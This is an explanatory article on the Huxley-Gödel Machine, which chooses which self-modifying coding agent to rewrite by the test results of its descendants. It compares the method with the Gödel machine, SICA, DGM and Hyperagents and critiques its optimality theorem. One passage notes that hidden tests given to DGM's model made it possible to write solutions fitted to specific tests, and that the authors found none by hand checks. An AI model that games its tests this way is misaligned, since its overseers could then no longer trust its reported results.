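# The Huxley-Gödel Machine: choosing self-modifications of a coding agent by the performance of its descendants

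## Self-rewriting programs, from the Gödel machine to the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) is a method for improving a coding agent, meaning a language model together with the program that lets it read, edit and run code. The agent rewrites that program to produce a new agent, which can then do the same. After some rounds, the system has many versions and must choose which one to build on next. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that the scores of a version's descendants are a better guide to this choice than the version's own test score, and that the version with the best score is often a poor pick.

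The eight researchers behind HGM work at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia. "Huxley" refers to the biologist Julian Huxley, from whom they took the idea of a clade, an ancestor together with all its descendants. "Gödel" refers to the Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that it should. Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of the eight, proposed the Gödel machine in 2003, and the researchers present HGM as an approximation of it.

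### Rewriting by proof

Schmidhuber (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, traces his work on self-improving programs back to a diploma thesis that took an evolutionary method for writing programs and used it to evolve better versions of itself. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, added a strict condition for accepting a change.

The setting is a computer that lives once, for a finite number of steps $T$, taking inputs from an environment and sending outputs back. Its software, $p$, starts with two parts that run side by side. One is a problem solver, which can be any ordinary learning algorithm, even a bad one. The other is a proof searcher. The goal is to maximise a utility function, typically the expected sum of all rewards still to come:

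$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau) \;\middle|\; s, Env\right]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the machine, including its program, $Env$ is the state of the environment, $r(\tau)$ is the reward at step $\tau$, and $\mu$ is a probability distribution over the environment's possible reactions. Other goals, such as maximizing the worst-case outcome, work equally well if they can be stated formally.

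The software also contains axioms that describe how each hardware instruction changes the machine's state, what resources computation uses, which events count as reward, what the designer knows about the environment, and the utility function. They also describe the initial program, including its proof searcher. The program can contain this description of itself without circularity because, as Schmidhuber points out, a program can contain the means to print its own text.

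The searcher tries to derive theorems from these axioms. It runs small programs called proof techniques, which build proofs line by line. They can add lines only through a few built-in instructions, such as "add this axiom" or "apply this rule of inference", which prevents invalid steps. Each technique $w$ has a prior probability $P(w)$, which is higher for shorter programs. In phase $i$, the searcher runs every technique with $P(w) \ge 2^{-i}$ for at most $2^i P(w)$ steps, so longer techniques start in later phases.

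A technique can also write down a candidate rewrite of the software, which Schmidhuber calls *switchprog*. The search stops when it reaches a theorem of one particular form, the target theorem:

$$u[\text{run } \textit{switchprog} \text{ at time } t_1] > u[\text{keep running } p \text{ at time } t_1]$$

The machine then checks that $t_1$ has not passed, waits until $t_1$, and transfers control to *switchprog*, which may overwrite almost everything, including the proof searcher. The proof doesn't have to calculate the value of either side of the inequality. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of some subroutine outweighs the short time needed to install the change, even without knowing the exact gain.

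The machine takes the first rewrite that passes, but this choice is still globally optimal because the right-hand side includes the value of continuing to search. If the machine keeps running $p$, it keeps searching and benefits from any better rewrites it would find later. A proof that switching beats not switching therefore also proves that switching now beats waiting for something better. This is Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem, and its proof takes a paragraph. The same reasoning covers later rewrites, since the value of a switch includes the value of every further self-change that it makes possible.

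The theorem needs a utility function that someone can formalise and axioms that do not contradict each other. "Optimal" is also relative to those axioms and to the machine's initial searcher. The theorem does not guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite, or that its final program will be good. A machine that never reaches a target theorem runs its original software for its whole life, which is consistent with the optimality result. Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must pass over improvements whose value it cannot prove, since by Gödel's incompleteness theorem any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. With limited time and memory, it must also pass over improvements whose value it cannot prove soon enough. He replies that humans cannot do much either where no proof exists, but this seems to overlook that people improve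 software every day by trying a change and looking at the result, without proving anything.

Nobody has built a full Gödel machine. Ten years after the proposal, Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, described an ongoing attempt in *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He regarded self-inspection as solved because his system could interrupt and examine a running process at about 50 million points per second on an ordinary desktop. The remaining task was to formally describe the machine's workings inside a program that the machine was running. It was also unclear how theorem provers would handle running code that has limited resources and contains the theorem prover.

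Steunebrink also named a possible obstacle in logic, Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent system of the usual strength cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. If a rewrite slightly alters the machine's proof searcher, the old searcher must first show that the new one will make good decisions later. The natural argument is that the new searcher acts only on what it has proved, and that what it proves is true. But the old searcher cannot prove the second claim about a system as strong as its own. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, showed in one formal model that a naive way around this difficulty can let an agent put off an important task forever.

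A simpler problem for programs built on language models is that no one has axioms from which to prove that a change will help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. Whether even this seemingly sure improvement helps depends on how the underlying model was trained, and a tool tuned for one setup may confuse the agent in another.

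### What these systems rewrite, and how they keep score

A language model on its own only produces text. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) explain in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* that, to do anything else, the model needs surrounding code that organises the calls to it and gives it tools. This code, with its prompts and control logic, is called the scaffold. A scaffold can be very small. The first agent in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, for example, had two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing files or overwriting them whole.

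A scaffold is software in an ordinary folder, so an agent that can edit software can edit its own scaffold. This leaves the model's weights, the numbers set by its training, unchanged. A survey, *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), uses a wider definition that also includes changes to the weights, and calls for evidence that the changed agent does better than its predecessor under comparable conditions.

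That evidence comes from benchmarks. In SWE-bench, an agent receives a real Python code repository and a description of a problem reported on the code-hosting site GitHub. The agent edits the repository, and hidden tests check whether the problem is fixed. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 such tasks that human reviewers have checked for solvability. SWE-bench Lite has 300, of which 93 are also in Verified, so the two are far from independent. Polyglot covers six languages, including C++, Rust and Java, and mostly asks for a solution from scratch in a single file. Its public leaderboard lets an agent see the test results once and try again. Zhang and colleagues allowed only one attempt, without that feedback, so their scores are lower than they would be under the leaderboard's rules.

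### Rewriting by trial

Schmidhuber and colleagues were already judging self-modifications by their results in the 1990s. Their "success-story algorithm" periodically undid self-modifications that had not led to faster reward. In a 2003 paper, Schmidhuber treated this method as theoretically much weaker than proof. It became worth reconsidering once language models could write working code.

Robeyns and colleagues' system, the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), follows the simplest rule available. It keeps an archive of every agent so far with its results. In each round it tests the newest agent, finds the best one in the archive, and has that agent read through the archive, choose an improvement and write it into its own code. "Best" means highest utility, where half the weight goes to the benchmark score and a quarter each to low cost and speed:

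$$U = 0.5\,p_{\text{score}} + 0.25\left(1 - \min\left(1, \tfrac{p_{\text{cost}}}{\$10}\right)\right) + 0.25\left(1 - \min\left(1, \tfrac{p_{\text{time}}}{300\text{ s}}\right)\right)$$

A run that hits the 300-second time limit loses half its utility. Over 15 rounds, at a cost of about $7,000, SICA's score on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to a peak of 53%. The agents' changes to themselves included tools that edit part of a file instead of replacing all of it. The score fluctuated, from 47% in round 9 to 27% in round 13 and 53% in round 14. Each of the 50 tasks is worth two percentage points, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate the agent's ability. A separate run produced little improvement on mathematics and science questions, where the underlying model was already strong.

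The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) appeared a month after SICA, from a team at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the Tokyo company Sakana AI. (Schmidhuber, a co-author of HGM, became an adviser to Sakana AI in September 2026 while keeping his existing posts, according to the company's *The Next Frontier* (2026).) DGM also keeps an archive, but any agent in it with a less than perfect score can become a parent. The archive forms a tree, with the initial agent at the root and every other agent linked to the one that produced it.

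In each round, DGM draws a parent from the archive. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's logs from a failed task and proposes one general improvement, phrased like a feature request. The parent implements the request in its own code, producing a child. DGM first tests the child on 10 tasks to check that it can still edit code. It drops children that can't, which were almost half of them on SWE-bench, and tests the rest on 50 more tasks. On SWE-bench, a child that solves over 40% of these and ranks among the top two goes on to a total of 200. In the SWE-bench runs, o1's instructions also included the hidden tests for the failed task, which made cheating possible. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and code changes by hand and found no solutions written to fit particular tests.

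The draw is random but weighted. An agent with score $\alpha_i$ (between 0 and 1) and $n_i$ children that can still edit code gets the weight

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha_i - 0.5)}} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + n_i}$$

and its chance of selection is $w_i$ divided by the sum of all the weights. The first factor favours high scores, most steeply around 50%. The second favours agents that the search has not yet used much. A childless agent that solves half its tasks has a weight of 0.5, while a childless one that solves a fifth has about 0.047. Once the stronger agent has nine working children, its weight is down to 0.05 and the two are nearly level.

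After 80 rounds using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, DGM had improved from 20.0% to 50.0% on its SWE-bench tasks. On Polyglot, with o3-mini solving the test tasks, it improved from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The starting agent scored about the same on both sets, so the gap between 38.0% and 30.7% suggests that part of the gain was specific to the tasks used in the search. Most of the gain was not, and the agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which was not used in its search. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost an estimated $22,000.

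Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of DGM with one part changed.

| Version of DGM | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Initial agent makes all the modifications | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The second row approximates SICA's rule but omits SICA's scaffold and its weighting of cost and time, so it does not test SICA itself. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the eight-point gap on that benchmark is unlikely to be due to chance, although Zhang and colleagues do not report a standard deviation for the greedy version.

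*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) calls DGM the first practical Gödel machine built on a foundation model. That is generous, because DGM uses no proofs and cannot rewrite all of itself. Its agents rewrite their scaffolds, but the procedure that maintains the archive and selects parents is fixed, and Zhang and colleagues leave its self-modification to future work. In Schmidhuber's design, the proof searcher, which decides on rewrites, can itself be rewritten, and he says the optimality theorem depends on that.

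Because DGM's parent-selection rule is fixed, its quality matters a lot. Zhang and colleagues call it a key assumption that agents that score better on coding tests are also better at modifying themselves, since rewriting their own scaffold is a coding task too. Their SWE-bench run gives some reason to doubt this. The best agent's ancestors included two agents, at rounds 4 and 56, that scored worse than their parents. DGM reached their descendants because its rule gives weak agents some chance of being selected, but their low scores still reduced that chance. HGM instead credits such agents with what their descendants go on to achieve.

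## Clade metaproductivity and the claim to approximate a Gödel machine

Wang and colleagues use the word metaproductivity for an agent's capacity to lead to better agents through further self-modification. They call the gap between this capacity and the agent's own test score the Metaproductivity-Performance Mismatch. A high-scoring agent may have children that never beat it, while a mediocre one may have descendants that keep improving. For example, one edit might help an agent plan changes to its own code without helping it fix the bugs in SWE-bench. Another might fit the agent so closely to those bugs that the next edit is likely to break something.

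*Beneath the Surface* (2026) tests the mismatch directly, using four pools of four parent agents. Each parent started three separate modifications under the same procedure, and the researchers ran every parent and child eight times on a set of 20 or 27 test tasks. In all four pools, the parent with the highest score was not the one whose children improved most on average. That fits the mismatch, but a strong parent leaves less room for improvement, and some of its high score may be luck that its children don't share. A search also aims to find a high-scoring agent rather than a large improvement, and a parent at 60% whose children gain two points leads to a better agent than one at 30% whose children gain ten.

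HGM instead judges an agent by its clade, which consists of the agent and all its descendants. Julian Huxley introduced the term, from the Greek for "branch", in a 1957 article in *Nature*. Mammals form a clade, for example, and primates form a smaller one within it. Huxley contrasted clades with grades, which are groups of organisms at a similar level of complexity, whatever their ancestry. In those terms, SICA and DGM pick agents mostly by grade.

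### The value of a search and the value of a branch

Wang and colleagues define two measures of metaproductivity. Both refer to a policy $\pi$, meaning the full set of rules that a search follows: which agent to modify, which to test, and which to return at the end. The first measure is global metaproductivity (GMP):

$$\text{GMP}_\pi(\mathcal{T}, a) = E_{\mathcal{T}_B \sim p_\pi(\cdot \mid \mathcal{T}, a)}\left[U\left(\arg\max_{a' \in \mathcal{T}_B} \text{Score}_\pi(a')\right)\right]$$

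Here $\mathcal{T}$ is the current archive tree and $a$ is the agent that the search modifies next. $\mathcal{T}_B$ is the tree when the budget runs out, and $p_\pi(\cdot \mid \mathcal{T}, a)$ is the probability distribution over final trees if the search modifies $a$ now and follows $\pi$ from then on. $\text{Score}_\pi$ is the rule for picking the final agent, and $U$ is that agent's utility, the share of benchmark tasks it solves. The formula gives the average utility of the final agent over all the ways the search could go after modifying $a$.

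Reinforcement learning calls this an action value, or Q-value. It is the expected total reward from taking an action in a given state and following a fixed policy afterwards. Here the state is the archive, the action is the choice of agent to modify, and the only reward is the utility of the final agent. A search must start by modifying the initial agent $a_0$, so $\text{GMP}_\pi(\{a_0\}, a_0)$ is the expected result of the whole search, and a designer wants a policy that maximizes it.

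GMP counts every route by which modifying $a$ could help, including indirect ones. In the October 2025 version of the paper, Wang and colleagues note that a child can improve its parent's prospects by bringing in new information. In SICA, for example, the modifying agent reads through the archive, so even a failed child might teach it something. They consider GMP too broad to work with and define a local version, clade metaproductivity (CMP):

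$$\text{CMP}_\pi(\mathcal{T}, a) = E_{\mathcal{T}_B \sim p_\pi(\cdot \mid \mathcal{T}, a)}\left[U\left(\arg\max_{a' \in C(\mathcal{T}_B, a)} \text{Score}_\pi(a')\right)\right]$$

CMP differs from GMP only in that the final pick must come from $C(\mathcal{T}_B, a)$, the clade of $a$ in the final tree. If the scoring rule always identifies the best agent, CMP is the expected utility of the best agent that $a$'s clade will contain. It equals GMP for the initial agent, whose clade is the whole tree, and cannot exceed GMP for any other agent. The search still runs over the whole tree, so CMP depends on how much of the remaining budget the policy will spend on $a$'s descendants, and it is low even for a promising agent if the policy will spend little on them.

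Wang and colleagues describe CMP as a measure of self-improving ability, but it also reflects the agent's own score. A child inherits most of its parent's code and tends to start near its parent's score, so a strong agent can have a high CMP even if it is no better than others at modifying itself.

*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) reports that in DGM's SWE-bench run, the average change in score from parent to child was +1.1 points over 39 pairs, with a standard deviation of 7.2, which is within about one standard error of zero. A typical edit fixed about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6 others. The researchers then simulated the run with edits whose true effect averaged zero, keeping DGM's rules for choosing parents and admitting children. The median highest score across the simulated runs was 51%, compared with 50% in the real run. Selection among edits with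 no average benefit could therefore have produced the whole rise in score. A clade that succeeded by luck still contains better code and can be a good place to search, but its success is weak evidence that its founder was good at self-modification.

### What the theorem assumes

Wang and colleagues link CMP to the Gödel machine through Theorem 1, which states that under certain assumptions, access to a CMP oracle is sufficient to implement a Gödel machine. The oracle is an imaginary device that returns the exact CMP of any agent. They list four assumptions in the main text and two more in an appendix.

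The search is scored only on its final agent, which suits a project meant to deliver one good agent. Tests are also assumed to be repeatable, meaning that an agent's expected result on a task does not depend on when it is tested or what happened before. This is nearly true of coding benchmarks, which reset the environment for each test.

One large assumption the appendix adds is that the machine has complete access to the utility function. Such a machine can determine how good every agent is without testing it, so the appendix removes testing from the available actions. The theorem also requires the utility function to stay fixed. University of Cambridge's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) describes a search that picks agents by clade scores, as HGM does, but uses separate evaluators to grade them. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) goes further and lets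 the evaluators evolve along with the agents, a change in the evaluation standard that the theorem does not cover.

The remaining assumptions are that the budget is finite and known in advance, that proofs use none of it, and that each self-modification uses exactly one unit. Real self-modifications differ in length and price, and tests cost money too. When Wang and colleagues compared HGM with DGM and SICA, they set the budget at 800 tests, whereas the theorem's budget is a number of modifications, and tests are assumed to be unnecessary.

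### One parent, one child

The proof concerns a much smaller decision problem than searching an archive. The machine holds one agent, the parent, which has just produced a child. It observes these two agents and the remaining budget $b$, then either accepts the child as the new parent or keeps the old one. The chosen agent then produces a new child, and $b$ falls by one. When $b$ reaches zero, the machine returns either the last parent or the last child, and that agent's utility is its only reward. This is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), meaning that the machine sees only part of the current state. The full state includes the tree of all agents made so far, but the machine cannot go back to earlier ones.

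Suppose that the machine chooses agent $a$, which may be the parent or the child. The next child is then a modification of $a$, and the next choice is between $a$ and that child, both of which belong to $a$'s clade. The same is true after every later step, so the last parent and the last child are in $a$'s clade as well. The scoring rule gives 1 to one of those two agents and 0 to all others. Picking the top-scoring agent from $a$'s whole clade therefore gives the same result as picking from the last pair. Writing $s$ for the current state, including the tree and the budget, this means that

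$$\text{CMP}_\pi(s, a) = Q_\pi(s, a)$$

where $Q_\pi(s, a)$ is the expected final utility of choosing $a$ now and following $\pi$ afterwards. The oracle thus gives the machine the value of accepting and the value of rejecting, and the machine takes the larger. In a tie it keeps the parent, as the original Gödel machine does, since its target theorem requires a strict improvement. A policy that always takes the action with the highest value, by its own action values, is optimal. This is a standard result in reinforcement learning, the Bellman optimality equation.

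### How much the theorem establishes

The proof is correct for the problem it describes, but much of the result comes from the definitions. Wang and colleagues define the Gödel machine here as an optimal policy for the accept-or-reject problem. Anyone who knows the exact value of every action can act optimally in any problem, so the only new step is equating CMP with the action value. GMP can be equated with it too, without any argument about clades, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer CMP to GMP. The theorem also leaves the hard part to the oracle, which would have to predict the edits that a language model will make over all the remaining steps.

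The oracle's CMP values also depend on a policy, which the theorem's short statement does not specify. Suppose that two modifications remain and the parent, at 0.5, cannot improve. Its child scores only 0.3, but would produce an agent at 0.4, which would in turn produce one at 0.9. Under a policy that rejects every later child, accepting this one leads to 0.4, so its CMP is lower than the parent's and the machine rejects it. Under the best policy, its CMP is 0.9. Exact CMP values for a mediocre policy let the machine do at least as well as that policy, but don't make it optimal. The proof works because the machine uses the values of its own behaviour, which is already optimal. HGM doesn't have these values and instead learns from trees built by its own imperfect rules.

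I think the most serious gap is that HGM keeps an archive, while the proof depends on not having one. This gap would remain even with a perfect oracle.

 

A made-up example, which does not come from the paper, shows the difference. One modification is left. Agent X scores 0.6 and cannot improve. Agent Y scores 0.4 and has a 30% chance of producing a child at 0.9. Otherwise its child is no better than Y itself. The CMP of X is 0.60, and the CMP of Y is

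$$0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.4 = 0.55$$

If accepting Y means giving up X, the machine should stay with X, as CMP recommends. In an archive, X remains available whatever happens to Y. If Y's child disappoints, the search returns X, so the expected result of modifying Y is

$$0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.69$$

| Next agent to modify | Expected result if the other agent is lost | Expected result with an archive |
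|---|---|---|
| X | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Y | 0.55 | 0.69 |

The GMP values in the last column reverse the ranking. An archive protects the search against bad outcomes, so what matters is the chance of beating the best agent it already has. Y's likely failure still lowers its CMP, so CMP undervalues risky agents. Wang and colleagues show that a search with an archive can imitate the accept-or-reject machine by ignoring every agent except the current pair. But in this example the imitation ends with 0.60, while a search that used its archive properly would average 0.69.

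Other designs give descendants a smaller role. In *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026), a parent's "descendant potential" depends on how many of its $n$ descendants improved on their own parents. If $s$ of them did, the potential is

$$g = \frac{\alpha + s}{\alpha + \beta + n} - \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta}$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ pull the estimate towards a neutral starting value, so an agent without descendants gets zero. With both constants set to 1, an agent with three improvements among four descendants gets about 0.17. The system adds this to the parent's score with a small fixed weight, enough to separate similar candidates but not to override measured quality. The formula ignores the size of each improvement, so it would not solve the problem of X and Y either. But it separates a record of improvement from a high starting level, whereas CMP combines the two.

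The assumptions also remove much of what made Schmidhuber's original machine hard to build. That machine has only one life, must spend resources searching for proofs, and can rewrite its own proof searcher. In the accept-or-reject problem, trials are repeatable, proofs use no resources, and the agents can change but can't rewrite the rule for judging them, which stays outside the tree.

Wang and colleagues are open about most of this. They list the assumptions beside the theorem, explain how their setting differs from Schmidhuber's, and claim that HGM approximates the Gödel machine only in the sense that it estimates CMP in this setting. The paper's title omits this limit and calls HGM "an approximation of the optimal self-improving machine". *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* later summarised the theorem as holding "under reasonable assumptions". It is reasonable to assume that tests are repeatable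 and that only the final agent counts, but hardly reasonable to assume that proofs use no resources and that the utility function is fully known.

### Making the modifier modifiable

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) restores part of the self-reference that the theorem leaves out. It starts from a limit of DGM, which Jenny Zhang also led: each agent's instructions on what to improve come from a fixed, handwritten procedure. DGM's assumption that better coders are better self-modifiers also breaks down outside coding, because getting better at writing poetry, for example, does not make an agent better at editing its own code.

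A hyperagent is a single program with two parts, a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that modifies the program. The meta agent can edit any of the code, including its own. Both parts start simple. The task agent makes one call to a language model and returns the answer. The meta agent receives the location of the code, the results of earlier tests and the number of rounds left, and has tools for running commands and editing files. As in DGM, an archive stores the variants.

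On Polyglot, the system's score rose from 14.0% to 34.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search and from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark, slightly below DGM's results. Zhang and colleagues also ran it on two other tasks: predicting whether a conference accepted a paper, and writing reward functions that train a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives median scores from five runs on test tasks that the search had not used.

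| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM customised by hand for each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Full hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the initial agent scored zero on paper review because its answers were in the wrong format. Some of the gain therefore came from learning how to submit an answer, so the starting score of zero exaggerates the progress. The full system's lead over the versions with a fixed meta agent or no archive was statistically significant, but its lead over the hand-customised DGM was not significant on either task.

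Another experiment comes closer than CMP to isolating skill at self-modification. Zhang and colleagues froze a meta agent, let it generate 50 new task agents, and measured how much the best of them improved on the starting one, a gain they call imp@50. The task was grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, which none of the hyperagents had seen before. The initial meta agent had a median gain of 0.0. Hyperagents from the paper-review and robot runs, which the researchers had selected for their descendants' gains, reached 0.630. Transferring only the meta agent gave 0.620, and transferring only the task agent gave 0.100, so the benefit came almost entirely from the part that makes modifications. These meta agents had built, among other things, a memory of past attempts and a score tracker.

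Earlier experience may mostly give hyperagents a head start. When Zhang and colleagues let the meta agents keep changing for 200 rounds, hyperagents with earlier experience reached 0.640 and those without it reached 0.610, but the difference was not significant. In the main experiments, they also kept the tests fixed and chose parents with a fixed, handwritten rule like DGM's, so a hyperagent could rewrite how it made its children but not how parents were chosen.

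## How the algorithm chooses what to modify and what to test

At each step, HGM either has one agent modify itself, which adds a new agent to the tree, or has one agent attempt one benchmark task. SICA and DGM instead run every new agent on a batch of tasks as soon as it is created. Wang and colleagues object that these systems keep testing an agent that has failed nine tasks in a row, while an older agent with some successes gets no more tests. HGM can stop testing a bad agent after a few failures.

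### A new agent or another test

Their pseudocode, Algorithm 1, starts each step by choosing between the two actions. HGM makes a new agent if

$$N^{\alpha} \ge |\mathcal{T}|$$

and runs a test otherwise. Here $N$ is the number of tests so far, $|\mathcal{T}|$ is the number of agents in the tree, and $\alpha$ is 0.6 in all the experiments. This gives about 55 agents after 800 tests and 220 after 8,000. New agents become rarer as the search goes on, with about 8 tests between one and the next when the tree has 10 agents, and about 24 when it has 55. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, ran HGM for 200 tests and got 24 modifications, as the rule predicts.

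The rule comes from UCB-Air, a 2008 method for bandit problems, in which someone chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. UCB-Air is designed for an unlimited supply of options and limits how fast new ones are added. Researchers usually treat each new option in such problems as an independent draw from a fixed pool. A coding agent inherits most of its code from its parent, so any guarantees that depend on independence don't carry over to HGM. Wang and colleagues do not report trying other values of $\alpha$.

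### Choosing the agent to modify

To choose a parent, HGM would ideally know every agent's CMP. It uses this estimate instead:

$$\widehat{\text{CMP}}(a) = \frac{n^C_{\text{success}}(a)}{n^C_{\text{success}}(a) + n^C_{\text{failure}}(a)}$$

The two counts are the total numbers of tests that the agents in $a$'s current clade, including $a$, have passed and failed. Each new result is added to the counts for the agent that took the test and for all its ancestors.

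HGM doesn't simply take the agent with the highest estimate, because a clade that has passed 3 of 3 tests may well be worse than one that has passed 80 of 100. It uses Thompson sampling, a method from 1933 that draws a random value for each option from a distribution describing what its true quality might be, then takes the option with the highest draw. For each agent, HGM draws from

$$\text{Beta}\left(\tau(1 + n^C_{\text{success}}(a)),\; \tau(1 + n^C_{\text{failure}}(a))\right)$$

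With $\tau = 1$, this is the standard distribution for an unknown pass rate when all rates are considered equally likely before testing. It is wide after a few tests and narrow after many, so agents with little evidence sometimes get a draw high enough to be selected.

The multiplier $\tau$ is $B/b$, the total budget divided by the remaining budget. It starts at 1, reaches 2 halfway through, and is 10 when a tenth of the budget is left. Raising $\tau$ keeps the average draw the same but narrows the distribution, as if HGM had counted every result (and the two added ones) $\tau$ times. The choice of parent is therefore fairly random at first and almost fixed by the end.

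Suppose agent A has passed 8 of 10 tests, and its children A1 and A2 have passed 3 and 4 of 10. Agent B has passed 5 of 10, and its children B1 and B2 have passed 7 and 9 of 10. A has a higher score than B, but B's clade has passed 21 of 30 tests, compared with 15 of 30 for A's clade. The table shows each agent's chance of being the next parent under HGM's rule with $\tau = 1$ and under DGM's rule, assuming these six agents are the only candidates and all of them can still edit code.

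| Agent | Own tests passed | Clade tests passed | CMP estimate | Chance under HGM | Chance under DGM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8/10 | 15/30 | 0.50 | under 1% | 12% |
| A1 | 3/10 | 3/10 | 0.30 | under 1% | 4% |
| A2 | 4/10 | 4/10 | 0.40 | under 1% | 10% |
| B | 5/10 | 21/30 | 0.70 | 9% | 6% |
| B1 | 7/10 | 7/10 | 0.70 | 13% | 32% |
| B2 | 9/10 | 9/10 | 0.90 | 78% | 36% |

HGM ranks B2 highest. B2 has no descendants, so its estimate is just its own score, and a purely greedy rule would also choose it.

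An agent like B can never have the highest estimate in the tree. A clade's pass rate is a weighted average of the founder's own rate and the rates of its children's clades, so if the founder's own rate is below this average, at least one child's clade must be above it. The estimate therefore always ranks a descendant above such an ancestor, even though Wang and colleagues motivate it by the value of a modest ancestor whose descendants keep improving. The ancestor can be chosen again only because the draws are random and the added 1s affect small samples.

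The clade counts mainly demote agents like A, whose children have scored poorly. If B2 now has two children that each pass only 2 of 10 tests, its estimate falls from 0.90 to 13/30, or 0.43, and B1 takes the lead. A greedy rule would keep choosing B2 because it passed 9 of 10 tests itself, even if that score was partly luck.

### A present average for a future best

CMP depends on the agent that the search will eventually pick from a clade, ideally the best one, while the estimate is an average over the agents that exist now. Failed agents lower the estimate but don't harm the final result, so a clade with one excellent agent and several failures can still be a good place to search.

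HGM partly corrects for this through its choice of which agent to test. It draws a value for every agent that still has untried tasks, this time using only the agent's own results:

$$\text{Beta}\left(\tau(1 + n_{\text{success}}(a)),\; \tau(1 + n_{\text{failure}}(a))\right)$$

The agent with the highest draw attempts one more task. Better agents therefore tend to collect more tests and count for more in the clade average. For example, if two agents have passed 9 of 10 and 1 of 10 tests, their pooled average is 0.50. If the better one then takes 40 more tests and passes 36, keeping the same rate, the average rises to 0.77. Wang and colleagues call this a "soft maximum", and in their October 2025 version they state that giving better agents more weight is a design aim.

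The correction is limited because no agent repeats a task. On a set of 60 tasks, even the best agent can contribute only 60 results, while the clade can keep adding weak agents. The Beta distribution also treats all of a clade's tests as having the same chance of success. A large clade therefore gets a narrow distribution even if its members differ widely, and the draws understate the uncertainty about its next child's quality. Wang and colleagues base their case for the estimate on measured correlations. They give no bound on the gap between the estimate and CMP, and a bound would probably require an assumption about how a child's ability depends on its parent's.

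The scheduler also has an odd effect on untested agents, whose draws come from $\text{Beta}(\tau, \tau)$. This distribution is spread evenly between 0 and 1 at the start of the search but concentrates around 0.5 near the end. If the good agents on a benchmark pass 60% of their tests, an agent that arrives with 1% of the budget left will almost never be tested. If the good agents pass only 30%, a late arrival will usually be tested ahead of the others until it has failed a test or two.

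Algorithm 1 does not specify which task the chosen agent is tested on. If agents are tested on different tasks, their pass rates may differ partly because of the tasks. Liu and colleagues' system, the Mendel Gödel Machine (MGM), favours tasks that at least one agent has already failed. These tasks are more likely to expose weaknesses, and reusing them produces more cases where two agents have tried the same task.

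### The agent that the search returns

When the budget runs out, HGM returns what Wang and colleagues call the best-belief agent, to avoid picking one that was merely lucky in a few tests. An agent that has passed 5 of 5 tests has a higher raw score than one that has passed 45 of 50, but much less evidence behind it. Under the Beta distribution with $\tau = 1$, the true pass rate has a 99% probability of being above 0.46 for the 5/5 agent and above 0.76 for the 45/50 agent, so a cautious rule would choose the 45/50 agent.

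In words, the rule is to take the agent with the highest $\epsilon$ percentile of this distribution. The printed formula is different:

$$\arg\max_{a \in \mathcal{T}_B} I_\epsilon(1 + n_{\text{success}}(a),\; 1 + n_{\text{failure}}(a))$$

The regularised incomplete beta function $I_\epsilon$ gives the probability that an agent's true pass rate is below $\epsilon$. Its inverse gives a percentile. Maximising $I_\epsilon$ would favour the agent most likely to fall below $\epsilon$, which is the opposite of the paper's aim. The paper also sets $\epsilon = 1$, which gives every agent the same value because no pass rate can exceed 1.

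Most likely, $\epsilon = 1$ means the first percentile and the formula should contain the inverse function. That would give the cautious rule in the example above. Anyone reimplementing HGM should check the rule in the released code.

### Running many steps at once

A single test can take a long time. Wang and colleagues allowed an hour for each run of an agent in their comparison with DGM and SICA, and five hours in their largest experiment. HGM therefore runs one step on each available processor and starts another as soon as one finishes, using the latest results. When it decides whether to create a new agent or run another test, it also counts the steps still in progress. DGM also does some work in parallel. Zhang and colleagues ran two rounds at a time on SWE-bench and four on Polyglot.

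HGM begins by making five simultaneous modifications of the initial agent, so that the early tests aren't concentrated on whichever children are ready first. The tree then has six agents, so under the rule HGM makes the next modification after 20 tests.

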